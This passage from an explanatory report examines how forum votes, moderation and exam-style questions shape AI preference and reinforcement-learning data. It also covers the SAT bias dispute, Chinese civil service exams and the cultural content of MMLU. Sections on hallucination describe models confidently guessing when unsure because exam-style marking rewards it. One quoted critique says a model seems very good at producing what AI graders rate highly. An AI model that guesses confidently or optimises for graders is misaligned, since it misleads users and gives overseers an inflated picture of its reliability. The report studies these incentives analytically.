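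The survey provides little information about people who gave up on the site. Someone who got a rude reply to their first question in 2015 and never came back is very unlikely to see an invitation to the survey on the site ten years later. If women, beginners or people writing in a second language give up more often than others, the votes reflect their judgment even less than a profile of current users would suggest.

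Pew's question about Reddit has a similar limit. Someone who lands on a thread from a search engine a few times a year and someone who votes on fifty comments every day may well both answer that they use Reddit.

### When the mix of voters changes a label

To see why these shares matter, take the loan pair again, with answer A against lending to the brother and answer B in favor. Suppose that 70% of group X prefer A, but only 20% of group Y do. If X casts 80% of the votes, the share for A is

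0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

and the pair enters the dataset with A marked as chosen. If each group casts half of the votes, the share is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

and the label flips to B, even though nobody has changed their mind. (Forum voters rate each answer separately, so this is a simplification, but the arithmetic is much the same.)

A forum whose members are representative can still produce unrepresentative labels if some groups vote more often than others. For example, if groups X and Y are the same size but each member of X votes four times as often, X casts 80% of the votes.

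More generally, if X casts a share w of the votes, and p_X and p_Y are the shares of each group that prefer A, then

support for A = w·p_X + (1 − w)·p_Y

In the example, the label flips when w reaches 60%. The formula also gives an estimate of how much a given imbalance matters, since the change in support equals the change in w multiplied by the difference between p_X and p_Y.

College graduates are about a third of American adults and about half of American Reddit users. If graduates and non-graduates were 50 points apart on a question, as X and Y are, and all users voted equally often, this imbalance would move the result by about 8 points, enough to flip a label only when the population is split fairly evenly. Men are about 53% of American users and 49% of adults, so a 50-point gap between men and women would move the result by only 2 points. If Americans and everyone else were 50 points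 apart, the result on a site where nearly half the users are American would differ from the world population's by more than 20 points. Of the imbalances with usable figures, nationality is the most likely to change labels, and a survey of Americans can't detect it.

These numbers are only a starting point because real voters don't vote equally often. The graduates on a subreddit have a larger effect if they vote more than its other users, and a smaller one if they mostly read without voting.

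There is good reason to think that most labels would stay the same with a different mix of voters. If there are two groups of voters, changing the mix can flip a label only when their majorities prefer different answers. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of the other prefer an answer because its code runs and the other answer's code doesn't. Whatever the mix, that answer gets between 80% and 90% of the votes. Similarly, people of every age and nationality prefer baking advice that makes their bread rise. SHP's makers looked for subreddits where answers have some objective basis. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, it may hardly matter who votes, as long as the voters can tell which one is right.

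The argument is weaker when both answers are right. Two replies to a question about seasoning a pan might both be correct, one blunt and two lines long, the other patient and detailed. Voters then choose by tone and length, and groups may well differ in which they prefer. So even in an entirely factual subject, many labels can reflect preferences about tone and length. Finding out how many would take an experiment that shows the same pairs to people from different groups and counts how often their majorities disagree.

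### Moderation

For most of Stack Overflow's history, a handful of users with at least 3,000 reputation points could close a question by voting. A closed question can't receive new answers. Accepted reasons for closing a question include that it duplicates another, lacks details or mainly calls for opinions.

Users earn most of their reputation from other users' upvotes, so people whose posts the community liked in the past decide which new questions it will answer. Newcomers have had far less influence, because for most of the site's history they needed a few points before they could even upvote. A question that closes before it has two answers can't produce a preference pair, so these decisions determine what a dataset covers as well as the preferences it records. The rule against opinion questions, like SHP's emphasis on objective subjects, makes the remaining labels less sensitive to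 who votes, but it means the model must learn about contested matters from other data.

On Reddit, volunteer moderators set and enforce each subreddit's rules. SHP's makers chose well-moderated subreddits with policies against harassment and bigotry. SHP contains no comments by moderators, but they still influenced the dataset because it includes only comments they allowed to stay.

Strict moderation may also reduce a community's influence on a model trained on all of SHP. AskHistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources and remove many comments, supplies 3,541 pairs, less than 1% of the dataset. The more casual AskCulinary supplies 50,367. One likely reason is that removing comments sharply reduces the number of possible pairs. If moderators remove seven of ten eligible comments in a thread, that number drops from 45 to 3. AskHistorians may also have fewer people who can answer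 its specialized questions.

SHP leaves out anything written by people who have deleted their Reddit accounts, but their votes on other people's comments presumably still count.

Platforms in China also moderate because the law holds them responsible for removing prohibited content, including much political speech. An opinion may therefore be absent from Zhihu or Tieba even though many users share it. A dataset builder can't tell from the surviving posts alone whether voters disliked an opinion or the platform had to remove it.

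### After chatbots

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and users' survey answers suggest that the missing questions are simple ones. In Stack Overflow's blog post *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% report visiting less for simple questions, while 16% visit more to check the sources of an AI answer. When they need an answer, 83% search online and 70% ask an AI.

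Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller poll from early 2026 in which only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone and 50% used both AI and Stack Overflow. In the 2025 survey, about 35% said that problems caused by AI tools led to at least some of their visits to Stack Overflow.

If people now take simple questions to chatbots, the questions still posted on the forum should be harder on average, or about tools too new for chatbots to handle well. Recent forum data would then be a worse sample of what people ask an assistant, because it would include fewer of the simple questions they still ask. But it might be more useful for training, because it would contain more of what models get wrong.

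The people may be changing along with the questions. Early-career and mid-career developers often start with AI, whereas experienced ones still turn to technical documentation first. Usable survey responses also fell 37%, from 49,009 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, even though the survey stayed open for seven weeks instead of less than four. Fatigue with long surveys may explain some of that fall, but the company recruits respondents mainly through its own channels, so fewer visitors would also mean fewer responses.

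Chatbots write some of the new posts. Stack Overflow banned chatbot answers in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, but moderators can't always recognize them, especially after a person has edited the text, so it is hard to say how common they are. SHP is old enough to avoid most of these posts, but in a dataset collected today, some of the "human" answers would come from a model, and the votes would partly measure how much forum users like a chatbot's writing.

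AI companies still get text from forums. Stack Overflow sells continuous access to its public data for training language models and lists Google Cloud and OpenAI as partners. Reddit signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Stack Overflow advertises more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators", so its customers appear to get the community's judgments along with the text. It is unknown whether they turn those judgments into preference pairs.

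Stack Overflow reports that one open model went from 14% to 32% "perfect" answers after fine-tuning on its data, and another from 37% to 55%. The company took the reference answers for this test partly from Stack Exchange, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with the forum. HumanEval provides better evidence because it runs the code a model writes, so its scores don't depend on what forum users like. On that test, the model InCoder rose from 5% to 9% with Stack Overflow data.

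In October 2026 the company was still advertising "decades" of technical knowledge to AI developers. Most of that period predates chatbots, so a laboratory that buys the archive now gets mainly questions from people who had no chatbot to ask, with votes from whoever was active on the site at the time.

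## What behaviour does the exam format reward?

The writer of an exam question already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the candidate does, whereas people post on forums because they need an answer. A developer who trains on exam questions may also adopt the exam's marking scheme, which determines whether a model does best by guessing, admitting ignorance or asking for more information.

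### How exam questions reach a model

Some preference datasets use exam questions as prompts, such as the civil service questions in *COIG-P*. The instructions for its model judges contain only the question and the answer being judged, so the exam's answer key is not used to decide the label.

Others come from older instruction collections. FLAN, one of the largest, consists of language tasks that researchers reworded as instructions for supervised fine-tuning. It includes ARC, from American school science tests, and RACE, from English exams for Chinese pupils aged about 12 to 18. The example answer is often a single word or letter, so a model that imitates it learns to stop after giving the answer.

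FLAN also supplies prompts for UltraFeedback, the preference dataset labelled by GPT-4. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes taking 3,000 prompts from the part of FLAN that includes worked reasoning and ten from each task in the other three parts. In those three parts, a school exam with tens of thousands of questions therefore supplies no more prompts than a task with a few hundred.

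Exam questions are especially useful for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which needs no preference pairs. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many of the problems come from competitions by way of a forum, but forum users' votes don't affect the reward. NuminaMath, a 2024 collection, combines Chinese school problems and olympiad problems with posts from Art of Problem Solving, a site where students discuss competition mathematics. Skywork-OR1, a 2025 collection, reuses much of NuminaMath. DAPO-Math-17k (2025) also takes problems from Art of Problem Solving, as well as from official competition pages. A language model then reworded them so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can check easily.

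### What an exam question assumes

An exam question has one right answer, which an authority fixed in advance, and it contains all the information a candidate needs. The question about lending money to a brother has no answer key, several replies could be good, and the best advice may depend on how large the loan is or why he never repaid the last one. A sensible friend would ask about these details, but an exam candidate would get no marks for asking.

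Test makers also remove ambiguous questions, which would justify asking for clarification. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One draft question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases did, so the final version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The test makers deleted questions they couldn't fix this way. This makes the marking fair, but a chatbot user may well type the draft version, and then the most helpful reply is to ask which country and period they mean.

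An exam question can be marked differently when it becomes a prompt in preference data. For mathematics, the judges in *COIG-P* score answers out of 10 for correctness, completeness, clarity and teaching value, with a maximum of 5 if the result is wrong. This rewards explanation, which an answer key doesn't measure. But an answer that shows no working should get only 1 or 2 points, so "I don't know" would score below a wrong answer with respectable working.

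UltraFeedback's scoring is more favourable to admissions of ignorance. GPT-4 rates each answer separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For FLAN questions, which come with reference answers, the honesty rating depends on whether an answer's confidence matches its accuracy. A confident mistake can lose points for both truthfulness and honesty, while an admission of ignorance may lose them only for helpfulness. Guessing on the same exam question can therefore be rewarded in one dataset and penalised in another.

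### When guessing pays

A logic problem in *COIG-P* describes a test with 29 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earns 5 marks, a wrong one costs 3, and a blank earns nothing. If a candidate is right with probability p, the expected gain from answering is

5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3

If a right answer earns 5 marks and a wrong one loses 3, answering beats leaving a blank on average when the probability of being right, p, is above 3/8, or 37.5%. With four options, a blind guess loses 1 mark on average. A candidate who can rule out two options gains 1 mark on average by guessing between the others. Without the penalty, the expected gain would be 5p, so any answer with a chance of being right would beat a blank.

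A penalty for wrong answers doesn't discourage guessing if other marking rules outweigh it. The test in the problem also has a pass mark. Candidates with at least 15 right answers get 10 extra marks, and everyone else loses 5. Someone with 14 right answers and one question left gains 20 marks by getting it right, and still risks only 3. Guessing raises their expected score when p, the chance of being right, is above 3/23, or about 13%, so even a blind guess is worthwhile.

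Reinforcement learning can pass the same incentive on to a model. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. It gets two attempts right and five wrong, and once it replies that it doesn't know. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its distance from that average:

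| Attempt | Right = 1, all else = 0 | Right = 5, wrong = −3, "I don't know" = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right (two attempts) | +0.75 | +5.63 |
| Wrong (five attempts) | −0.25 | −2.38 |
| "I don't know" (one attempt) | −0.25 | +0.63 |

Under right-or-wrong marking, training discourages the model from saying it doesn't know exactly as much as it discourages a wrong answer. When wrong answers are penalised, training encourages the model to say it doesn't know. Saying so is the right response to this question, because only two of the model's seven answers were correct, which is below the 3/8 threshold.

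If all eight attempts earn 0, none differs from the average, and the question has no effect on the model. The model therefore learns to guess only from questions it sometimes gets right. Multiple-choice exams have many such questions, since a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. A blind guess at a whole number between 0 and 999 succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so collections like DAPO-Math-17k should encourage guessing much less.

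### Kalai and colleagues on hallucination

This incentive is central to a well-known explanation of hallucinations, the plausible false statements that language models produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

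Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know a fact, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames exam-style marking for the failure to do so. Suppose model A always signals when it is unsure and never states a falsehood, and model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would admit ignorance. B does better on any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, because admitting ignorance always scores 0 while the best guess has some chance of scoring 1.

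"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews how ten popular benchmarks are marked. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a model judge score answers out of 10, but admitting not to know the answer may still score lower than giving an answer of fair quality that includes some false statements.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from benchmarks to behaviour. A test changes a model only if developers train for a high score, use scores to choose between versions of the model, or use the same marking as a reward. It is reasonable to assume developers do at least one of these, since they advertise these scores when they release a model. Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with a proof and a survey, but not with an experiment that trains the same model under two marking schemes.

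Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a right answer earns 1 point, saying "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. The test in the logic problem fits the same formula, with a penalty of 3/5 of the credit for a right answer and therefore a threshold of 3/8. Several real exams have used such penalties, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Exams reward guessing when they have no penalty for wrong answers, which is common but not essential to the format.

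Penalising wrong answers has its own problems. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and a single test can't set one that suits both a pub quiz and a prescription. Kalai and colleagues concede this but argue that even an arbitrary threshold helps if the question states it. Penalties can also reward declining too much. Jackson and colleagues subtract a point for each wrong answer, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth among the 36 they first tested. A choice between answering and declining also leaves out most of what a careful person does, such as replying "sometime in autumn" when asked for a birthday they only half remember.

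Some test makers now let models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis now uses the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks with right-or-wrong marking, with an added option not to answer.

### How often current models guess

The test that Jackson and colleagues built makes it possible to check the explanation against current models. Models answer thousands of specialized questions in law, health, software and other fields, without access to search. The instructions tell them that it is better to admit they don't know than to give a wrong answer. The guess rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is

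wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

Out of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, this measure is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it could not answer.

The rate differs greatly between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

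A model with a rate of 50% can still get most of its answers right. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, so roughly four in five of its answers were right. The corresponding figures for Gemini 4 Argon are 48% and 2%. The rate also doesn't distinguish guesses from sincere mistakes, so a model that is sure of a false date counts the same as one that made the date up.

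Which of these models looks best depends on the marking. The table applies different penalties to the same answers, with a maximum of 100 points:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.6 (as in the logic problem) | 55 | 55 | 47 |
| 1 (as in the company's own score) | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

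Opus scores highest with no penalty for mistakes, Carbon with a moderate penalty, and Argon with a very large one. The last two rows may be unfair to Opus, because these models might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated a penalty of 9. But most benchmarks mark without a penalty, as in the first row, where a developer would lose 17 points by replacing Opus's answers with Argon's. This large incentive is the one Kalai and colleagues describe.

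The incentive probably doesn't determine behavior by itself. All these companies compete on much the same benchmarks, yet a year earlier Google's models probably guessed more often than the others. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's 39%. These figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly, a guess rate of around 85%. By the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15%, before Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test. The rate for xAI's models also fell, from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20 that Artificial Analysis listed in spring 2026.

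So developers can greatly reduce guessing while exam-style benchmarks remain dominant. This counts against the strong version of the argument, that models will keep guessing until the main benchmarks change. It is much weaker evidence about whether exam-style training causes guessing, because Google hasn't published what it changed. If it began to penalize wrong answers during reinforcement learning, the result would support the claim that marking matters. It could also have added preference pairs that rank admitting ignorance above a confident mistake, or trained Argon to decline whenever several attempts at a question produce different answers.

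Size and ability don't explain the differences either. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models answer more questions correctly but don't consistently guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable overall than GPT-6 Astra but guesses more often. Artificial Analysis once listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with a guess rate of 1%. A very small model can answer few questions correctly, but it can still get a low guess rate by declining almost all the others.

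### Tone, hedging and asking back

Guess rates measure only one habit that exam-style training might encourage. A model could also learn to sound certain, to leave out qualifications that might contradict the answer key, or to answer an unclear request without asking what the user meant. The test of factual knowledge can't detect these habits, because its instructions require "JUST the answer" and its questions need no clarification. Kalai and colleagues list hedging and asking questions among the ways to signal uncertainty, but they analyse only the choice between answering and declining.

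Users complain about something similar. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of user reactions, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. One would expect this from a model trained mostly on problems with complete instructions and a fixed marking scheme. But this is one commentator's judgment of a model whose training data is secret, and other causes are possible, such as too little training on long conversations.

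A direct test would train three copies of one model. Two would train on the same exam questions, one with right-or-wrong marking and the other with a stated penalty, and the third would train on forum requests for advice. The researchers would then give all three copies new requests that lack a crucial detail, such as the size of the loan to the brother, and count how often each one asks for it, hedges or simply answers. Comparing the first two copies would isolate the effect of the marking. The third copy's training would differ in subject as well as format, so a fair comparison would also need exam questions about everyday dilemmas, and someone would have to write the answer key.

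## Whose knowledge and values do standardized tests carry?

The people who write an answer key decide what counts as correct. Their answers to questions about vocabulary, law or political doctrine, unlike their answers to sums, can depend on where they live and who employs them. Testing companies have spent decades checking their tests for questions that are unfairly hard for some groups. Governments sometimes choose exam content to change what students believe.

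### Measuring unequal difficulty

If 80% of one group and 60% of another get a question right, the question may be unfair, or the first group may know more about the subject. To tell these apart, test makers compare people of about equal ability from each group. If their performance on the question differs substantially, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how this works at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company that developed the SAT, an American college entrance exam. ETS usually treats people as equally able if they have the same score on the whole test.

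Suppose 100 people from a reference group and 100 from a focal group (the group that might be at a disadvantage) all have the same total score. On one question, 70 of the reference group and 50 of the focal group are right. The odds of a right answer are 70 to 30 in the reference group and 50 to 50 in the focal group, so the odds ratio is

(70 × 50) / (30 × 50) ≈ 2.3

A ratio of 1 would mean that the question was equally hard for both. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test questions, combines the results from every score level:

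α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

At each level, A and B are the numbers of people in the reference group who got the question right and wrong, C and D are the same numbers for the focal group, and N is everyone at that level. If 90 of 100 people in the reference group and 80 of 100 in the focal group get the question right at a higher score level, the combined ratio is (17.5 + 9) / (7.5 + 4), again about 2.3. The gap in right answers is 10 percentage points at the higher level and 20 at the lower one, but the odds ratio is nearly the same.

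ETS converts the ratio, α, to another scale using the formula −2.35 × ln α, so a ratio of 2.3 becomes about −2. Negative numbers mean the question is harder for the focal group. Questions between −1 and 1 go into category A, which test makers prefer. Those beyond 1.5 in either direction go into category C if enough people have answered them for a reliable estimate, and the rest go into B. Test makers may use a category C question only if the test needs it and a second reviewer agrees that the difference isn't unfair.

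That review is necessary because a ratio of 2.3 shows a difference in difficulty but not its cause. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. The question is fair on a licensing exam for nurses, since every nurse should know the answer, but it might not be on a test of general knowledge. Imperfect matching can also produce DIF. On a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few on geometry, two people with the same total are probably about equally good at algebra, but one may know much more geometry. The geometry questions could then show DIF even if nothing is wrong with them.

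The method cannot detect a bias that all the questions share equally. It compares each question with the rest of the test, so if every question is harder for a group to the same degree, that group's total scores fall but no single question stands out. Researchers need evidence from outside the test, such as later grades, to detect this kind of bias.

### The dispute over the SAT

The best-known argument about differential item functioning (DIF) began with Freedle (2003), in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*. Freedle reported that easy verbal questions on the SAT tended to favor White students over minority students with the same total score, while hard ones tended to do the reverse. Freedle suggested that cultural differences explain this pattern, because communities use the everyday words in easy questions in different ways, while people mostly learn the rare words in hard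 questions at school.

Freedle recommended giving colleges a second score for minority students, based only on the harder half of the test. This change would supposedly raise some students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points and shrink the average gap between White and minority students by a third.

ETS researchers replied that Freedle's calculation was wrong. Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, illustrates the mistake with two equally able groups and a question near the end of the test. In each group 40% get it right, but everyone in the first group answers it and half of the second group leave it blank. Freedle counted only the people who answered, which would raise the second group's success rate to 80% and create a difference where none exists. Counting everyone greatly reduced the benefit of the second score. ETS also objected that the data came from old tests,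 and that the harder half measures weaker students less reliably. Dorans and Zeller (2004), in *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, reported their own DIF results, which were inconsistent with Freedle's.

The College Board, which owns the SAT, blamed guessing. Its argument depends on test scores containing some luck, so that when two groups differ in average ability, people matched by score may still differ slightly in what they know. *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (2010) describes how this can produce false signs of DIF. The remaining difference in knowledge affects answers to easy questions, but many right answers to very hard ones are lucky guesses, which are equally likely in both groups. Because DIF averages out to about zero over a whole test, the lower-scoring group then appears to do worse than expected on easy questions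 and better than expected on hard ones, even if the wording is neutral.

In *Unfair Treatment?* (2010), Santelices and Wilson repeated the analysis with SAT data from 1994 and 1999, when ETS was already screening questions for DIF. Their sample contained Californian students whose best language was English, including about 700 African American students for the 1994 test and 900 for the 1999 test. They measured the correlation between DIF and the share of all students who got a question right. A negative correlation means that African American students did relatively better on harder questions, as Freedle had claimed. The strongest correlation was −0.41, and they concluded that the pattern was real. Wake Forest University's *New Research Finds Racial Bias in SAT* quotes them as limiting this conclusion to the verbal test and to African American students. Guessing does not easily explain why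 the pattern would be limited to the verbal test, because students also guess on hard mathematics questions.

Dorans pointed out that the correlation of −0.41 came from only one of two samples, which had answered the same questions but with the sections in a different order. In the other sample, the correlation was only −0.14. Inside Higher Ed reported a similar objection from the College Board, which called the results inconsistent and doubted that a Californian sample was broad enough.

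Dorans then analyzed the 1999 test with nationwide data from 227,931 White and 28,753 African American students. He emphasized a correlation of −0.18, calculated by measuring difficulty from African American students' results alone. With the measure that Santelices and Wilson used, the same data give −0.29, which is weaker than in their most striking sample, but the pattern is still present. On the 1994 test, the correlation was close to zero (−0.02) by Dorans's preferred measure.

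The effects on individual questions were small. On each of the 78 verbal questions on the 1999 test, the share of African American students who answered correctly was at most 9 percentage points below or 6 points above the share of White students with the same scores. Ten questions with a 10-point gap would change the average result by one question. Of the 468 verbal questions used that year, 452 were in category A, 15 in B and one in C, which was easier for African American students. Some of the 16 flags in B and C may be due to chance. According to *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing company ACT, a sizeable proportion of flags could be false when about 5% of questions are flagged.

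The two sides ended up closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*, Santelices and Wilson (2015) still consider the pattern real, though less common than Freedle reported. They found that the proposed second score was not significantly better than the ordinary SAT at predicting college results or at helping minority students gain admission. The evidence supports a weak relationship between difficulty and differential item functioning (DIF) on some verbal tests, but its cause remains uncertain.

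This dispute concerned groups within one country, on a test whose makers screen every question for fairness. ETS usually checks whether questions disadvantage women or American ethnic minorities, so a question that passes could still be much harder for an equally able student in Nairobi or Chengdu. When dataset builders take questions from a national exam for a model with users around the world, they go beyond the population for which the exam's makers checked fairness.

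### What the Chinese civil service test covers

Freedle's critics and defenders all assumed that the SAT should not reward a particular culture. But some exams openly require knowledge of one country and its government's positions. One example is China's Administrative Aptitude Test, a multiple-choice exam for civil service applicants. *COIG-P* includes questions from it.

The National Civil Service Administration runs the national exam and publishes a syllabus each year. Since 2018 the administration has been part of the Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages official appointments. Provinces hold their own exams with similar papers. The national syllabus long listed five parts, but the syllabus for the 2025 exam, published in October 2024, added political theory as a sixth.

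| Part | What it covers | Does the right answer depend on China? |
|---|---|---|
| Political theory | Communist Party doctrine, especially Xi Jinping Thought | Nearly always |
| General knowledge | Politics, law, economics, history, culture, geography, science | Often for law and history, rarely for science |
| Verbal comprehension | Meaning and main point of short texts | Seldom, though many texts are about Chinese society |
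| Quantitative relations | Arithmetic and word problems | No |
| Reasoning | Patterns in figures, definitions, analogies, arguments | Seldom |
| Data analysis | Conclusions from tables, charts and statistics | No, though the statistics are usually Chinese |

The exam already covered politics in its general knowledge part, and the change gave political theory a separate place. Question collections from before late 2024 draw on the five-part version, and their political content depends heavily on which parts their builders used.

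A candidate can answer a question about doctrine correctly without believing the doctrine. A hypothetical exam question asks what most fundamentally guarantees the success of China's reforms, and the answer key gives the leadership of the Communist Party. Candidates know the examiner wants the official position. If a dataset builder turns the question into a preference pair, with that answer chosen and another rejected, nothing in the pair shows that it came from an exam on Party doctrine, so the label marks the official position as simply the better answer. Adding "According to the Communist Party" to the prompt would turn it back into a question about what the Party teaches.

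### Can exam material change what people believe?

In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a reform of Chinese high school politics textbooks to test whether students who study official positions for an exam come to believe them or only memorize them. The government stated openly that it wanted to shape students' political and social views. The new books describe political participation without the Party's leadership as "disorderly" and markets alone as a cause of waste, instability and inequality. The word "election" appears 120 times in the new books and twice in the old ones. For every content change they studied, the researchers found a matching change in the official outline of the college entrance exam.

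Provinces introduced the books in different years between 2004 and 2010, always starting with new high school students. Two students from the same province who started high school a year apart could therefore have studied entirely different books. In spring 2013, the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and estimated

attitude = average for the entry year + average for the province + β × (1 if the student had the new books, 0 if not) + individual variation

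An invented example shows how this isolates β, the effect of the books. Students rate their trust in officials from 1 to 5. In a province that switches books, average trust rises from 3.2 among the last students with the old books to 3.5 among the first with the new ones. In a province that doesn't switch, it rises from 3.3 to 3.4 between the same two years. Assuming trust in the first province would also have risen by 0.1 without the switch, the estimated effect of the new books is 0.2.

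Students who had the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, considered China more democratic, and were more skeptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. These effects were modest, mostly between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation. The most common rating for trust in local government was 3 with either set of books, but the share of students who chose 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher with the new books.

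Cantoni and colleagues also estimated that, for the median question, 8% of the students who would otherwise have disagreed with the government's position came to share it. This is similar to or higher than estimates of Fox News's effect on American voters (3–8%).

The reform didn't achieve everything the government wanted. It had no significant effect on students' sense of national or ethnic identity, or on their political activity. Their attitudes to the environment moved slightly away from the government's goal, though this could be due to chance.

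Because students might give the answers they had learned were right, Cantoni and colleagues used questions unlike those in the exam, such as how much students trusted the police. The answers varied widely, and about two-thirds of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or below. Trust in banks, foreign investors and nongovernmental organizations didn't change, as one would expect if the books affected views of the government specifically. Some students may still have been cautious, but caution alone seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

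The sample is a more serious limitation. Peking University admits some of the best exam candidates in the country, so its students had probably learned the textbooks unusually well. But they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which might make them harder to persuade. Only 18.6% of undergraduates responded. The researchers later got 347 nonrespondents to fill in a paper version, and the effects went in the same direction for 8 of 12 groups of questions. The results for trust and attitudes to markets were similar, but those on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders were quite different.

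The study can't separate the effect of the exam from that of the textbooks and lessons. Science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less, showed similar changes in most attitudes, so high stakes don't seem to be necessary for these changes. A model trained only on exam questions and their answers would miss the three years of teaching, and the study provides no evidence about how that would affect the model. The study does show that official material can contain values as well as facts, and that people who study it may adopt some of those values.

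Democracies also argue about what schools should teach. Catalonia, a region of Spain with its own language, introduced teaching in Catalan for all pupils from 1983, and the policy is still contested. The economists Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found in 2013 that people who had more of their schooling under this system were more likely to feel more Catalan than Spanish. Cantoni and colleagues consider this evidence less clear than their own because the language and content of teaching changed together, during broad political change. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that only authoritarian governments influence identity or political views through schools.

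### How much local knowledge do exam questions need?

The best counts of what exam-style questions contain come from collections that researchers use to test AI models. These collections don't show that any model was trained on the questions. The best known is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers have used it for years to compare models, often in translation.

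Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had 200 people review 50 questions from each subject. At least three of them judged whether answering each question correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. The researchers classified 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) as culturally sensitive because at least half of the reviewers for each one said it did.

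| Subject area | Questions examined | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |

The share of culturally sensitive questions is probably higher in MMLU as a whole. Singh and colleagues took the same number of questions from every subject, but some of the largest subjects, such as professional law, are in the humanities. The humanities therefore make up 23% of the sample but about a third of MMLU. If the shares in the table hold for the rest of MMLU, roughly 35% of all its questions are culturally sensitive.

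Some of these questions are about non-Western cultures, although one sentence in *Global MMLU* suggests that all of them are Western. Among questions about a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4% South Asian, 3.1% East Asian and 1.1% African. About three-quarters of the Western ones were about the United States. Among questions about a single region, 64.5% required knowledge of North America and 20.4% of Europe. The instructions for a subject called Moral Scenarios specify US moral standards, so a model can answer those questions correctly without adopting the standards. The reviewers disagreed more about this subject than about any other.

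MMLU still contains questions about American law and history after it is translated into Hindi or Chinese. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 in many languages and compared each model's rank on all the questions with its rank on the culturally sensitive ones alone. An average of 5.7 models changed rank in each language, compared with 3.4 when the second ranking used only the other questions. A developer who chooses between models by their scores on a translated MMLU is therefore partly selecting for knowledge of the United States.

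For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered questions originally written in each language. Their collection has 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries and 44 languages. The exams include school and university tests, professional qualifications, and driving licences. About 40% of the questions came from existing collections, such as national versions of MMLU for China, Turkey and Iran, and the rest were newly collected.

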